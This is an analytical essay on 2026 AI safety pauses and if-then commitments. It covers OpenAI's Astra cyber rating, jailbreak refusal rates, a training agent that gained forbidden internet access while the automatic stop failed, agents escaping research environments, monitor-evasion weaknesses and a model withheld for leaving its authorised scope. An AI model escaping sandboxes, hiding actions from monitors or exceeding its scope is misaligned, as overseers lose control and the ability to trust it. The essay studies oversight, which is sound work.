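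On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out. It announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, extended its monitoring, and said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

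OpenAI started the stricter controls because the Critical rating might apply, 25 days before it confirmed the rating on 1 September.

The framework was vaguer about what had to stop. It commits OpenAI to halting development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate protections, which a company could do quickly and before any of them worked. In practice OpenAI was stricter. It kept work paused until the controls were working, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting. However, the large run for future versions of Astra restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical.

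The evidence for the rating seems strong. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it also tested Astra on 20 more recent flaws. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in well-defended software.

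The evidence that Astra was safe to release is harder to judge. In tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker can try more than once, though. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that block requests and monitor risky accounts. But the company gave no refusal rate that Astra had to reach, so it judged both how well the safeguards worked and whether that was good enough.

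OpenAI also built a test from the July incident, in which a model given very hard tasks could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. The 3/n bound applies here too. If OpenAI ran 100 tests, for example, zero attempts by Astra would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for a general release, but at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that the safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

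### The September pause

In September an AI agent in a training run gained limited internet access, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. The automatic stop did not work, and staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

If OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for top-priority alarms covered this alert, staff took five times as long as allowed. Whether a company can meet a written deadline depends on its staff and switches, and it can test both with a drill.

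OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's two conditions for restarting, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved.

NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's own report gives 20 September. OpenAI later said that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which fits 20 September. The 11 days seem to start when OpenAI stopped the affected run, and it decided on the wider pause afterwards, so most of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

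OpenAI red-teamed its research environments by having teams of AI agents try to escape from them. Some succeeded, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found. According to The Tribune, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Since then it has trained its most advanced models without live internet access.

OpenAI says it met both conditions. However, the red-teaming condition required only that the testing be done, so a team could meet it even after finding a dozen weaknesses. A stricter condition would allow training to resume only after a set number of new escape attempts had failed since the last repair. The beetle team requires two good surveys in a row for much the same reason.

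Outsiders had only a limited view of the restart. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI published its account of the restart, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

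### Safety cases and a withheld model

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deploying a system, whereas OpenAI would require them earlier, while a model is still in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

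Under the proposal, a run would stop by default unless somebody made a safety case for continuing. Congress set the same default for weapons programmes with large cost overruns, and most of those programmes have been certified and continued. Whether runs stop would therefore depend largely on who judges the safety case.

OpenAI had a safety case for the run that went wrong in September. It relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Because these assumptions were written down, the company could identify which one had failed. Developers could also turn each assumption into a trigger, with a named indicator and a fixed response if the assumption proves false. The September pause would then have been automatic instead of something OpenAI decided on afterwards.

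Some of OpenAI's suggestions come close to this. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists alerts that automatically pause a training run, tamper-proof records of what agents did, and thresholds that block a run if models too often recognise that they are being tested. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't apply to a model already in use.

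Also on 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the previous Astra model its most aligned so far, partly because it was much better than Sol at staying within scope, but that result was evidently a poor guide to how its successor would behave.

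In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. These are stage gates, but the company gave no pass mark for staying within scope, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or what would allow its release.

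### Outside evaluators and shared limits

At each of these points, OpenAI's own staff judged the evidence. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a board committee oversees them. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* lists other companies' own oversight bodies: two safety councils at Google DeepMind, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to hosting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), companies had not yet agreed on basic standards for such evaluations. Embedded evaluators could have examined the September repairs before training resumed. If they can only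 advise, their role will be much like that of a clinical trial's data monitoring committee.

OpenAI also proposed international technical standards that month, including oversight rules that would trigger an immediate review and shared measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research. It did not intend the standards as a licensing system, and each government would decide whether to make them law.

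On 30 November OpenAI suggested a series of limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, starting with how well people can monitor a model. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify the first limit or what a developer must do to pass. The six checkpoints for cloud brightening had the same gap. However, a shared limit would address Anthropic's complaint about stopping alone.

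### Preset and improvised pauses compared

| Case in 2026 | Preset or improvised | What stopped | Restart condition | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, August | Preset, by the Critical cyber threshold | Work on Astra that fell short of stricter controls | Meeting those controls | OpenAI, with outside tests of the model planned |
| OpenAI's model for long tasks, by July | Improvised | Internal access | New tests, monitoring and user controls, chosen after the failures | OpenAI |
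| OpenAI training after the Hugging Face incident | Improvised, under a general promise | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and the largest run for longer | Security requirements set after the incident | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments, summer | Apparently improvised | Those environments, for several weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | Improvised | Training, evaluation and use with tools | Closing the gap and more red-teaming | OpenAI. METR and Redwood had not verified its fixes to earlier weaknesses |
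| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unclear | Public release | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | OpenAI |

Only the Astra pause clearly followed a specific trigger that a company had published beforehand. Most published triggers are based on a model's capabilities, whereas most of these pauses began with a model's actions. Companies could close much of this gap by adding triggers for incidents. For example, any unauthorised access to an outside system would halt similar runs until a named reviewer agrees to restart them.

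### Whether companies loosen triggers as they get close

Critics suspect that companies relax their limits when their models are about to reach them. Anthropic dropped its pledge the same month it found it harder to rule out that a new model had reached an older threshold for automating research. xAI removed thresholds that its Grok 4 model had already exceeded. Eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite partly to that finding.

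A company learns most about a danger as it gets close, so good and bad reasons for changing a rule arise at the same time, and the timing of a change is weak evidence of bad motives. A better test is whether the new rule allows something the old one would have stopped. By that test, Anthropic and xAI loosened their rules. OpenAI's August changes tightened its rules by adding requirements during training, and it applied the Critical threshold to Astra as written. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but it is reasonable to suspect that developers loosen rules as they near a limit.

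Some critics propose *retroactive* if-then commitments, under which developers would now keep the promises a sensible person would have made in 2020. They argue that such a person would have pledged to pause if an AI appeared to deceive people or to fake agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close. The critics conclude that developers should pause at least until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and developers have put them in place. They don't think it matters much if some of the cases are ambiguous, because the commitment is meant to trigger a pause when a system looks potentially dangerous.

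This is a good way to notice that standards have slipped, as when the beetle team came to treat 6% damage as normal. The usual reply is that early thresholds were badly chosen. People in 2020 had not seen models like today's, and some of the behaviour that would have alarmed them appeared in systems too weak to do much harm. One defender of company policies thinks a global pause in 2023 would have prevented almost no catastrophic risk and would have kept researchers from learning from the models that followed.

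Another weakness of a retroactive commitment is that nobody actually made it. Someone writing one today knows what models have done since 2020 and can choose a condition that models have already met, much as a researcher can choose a cut-off after seeing the data.

Commitments that companies actually published avoid this problem. When OpenAI's first framework came out, the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* approved of its separate thresholds for release and for further training. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed setting conditions in advance but objected that the thresholds were too high. So correcting badly chosen early thresholds may sometimes mean lowering them.

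A company could assess each new model against both its old published thresholds and its current ones. If a model crossed an old threshold but not the current one, an outside panel would review the difference and publish its view. The company wouldn't have to stop work because of a threshold it now considers wrong, but it would have to defend the change while people could still compare the two versions.
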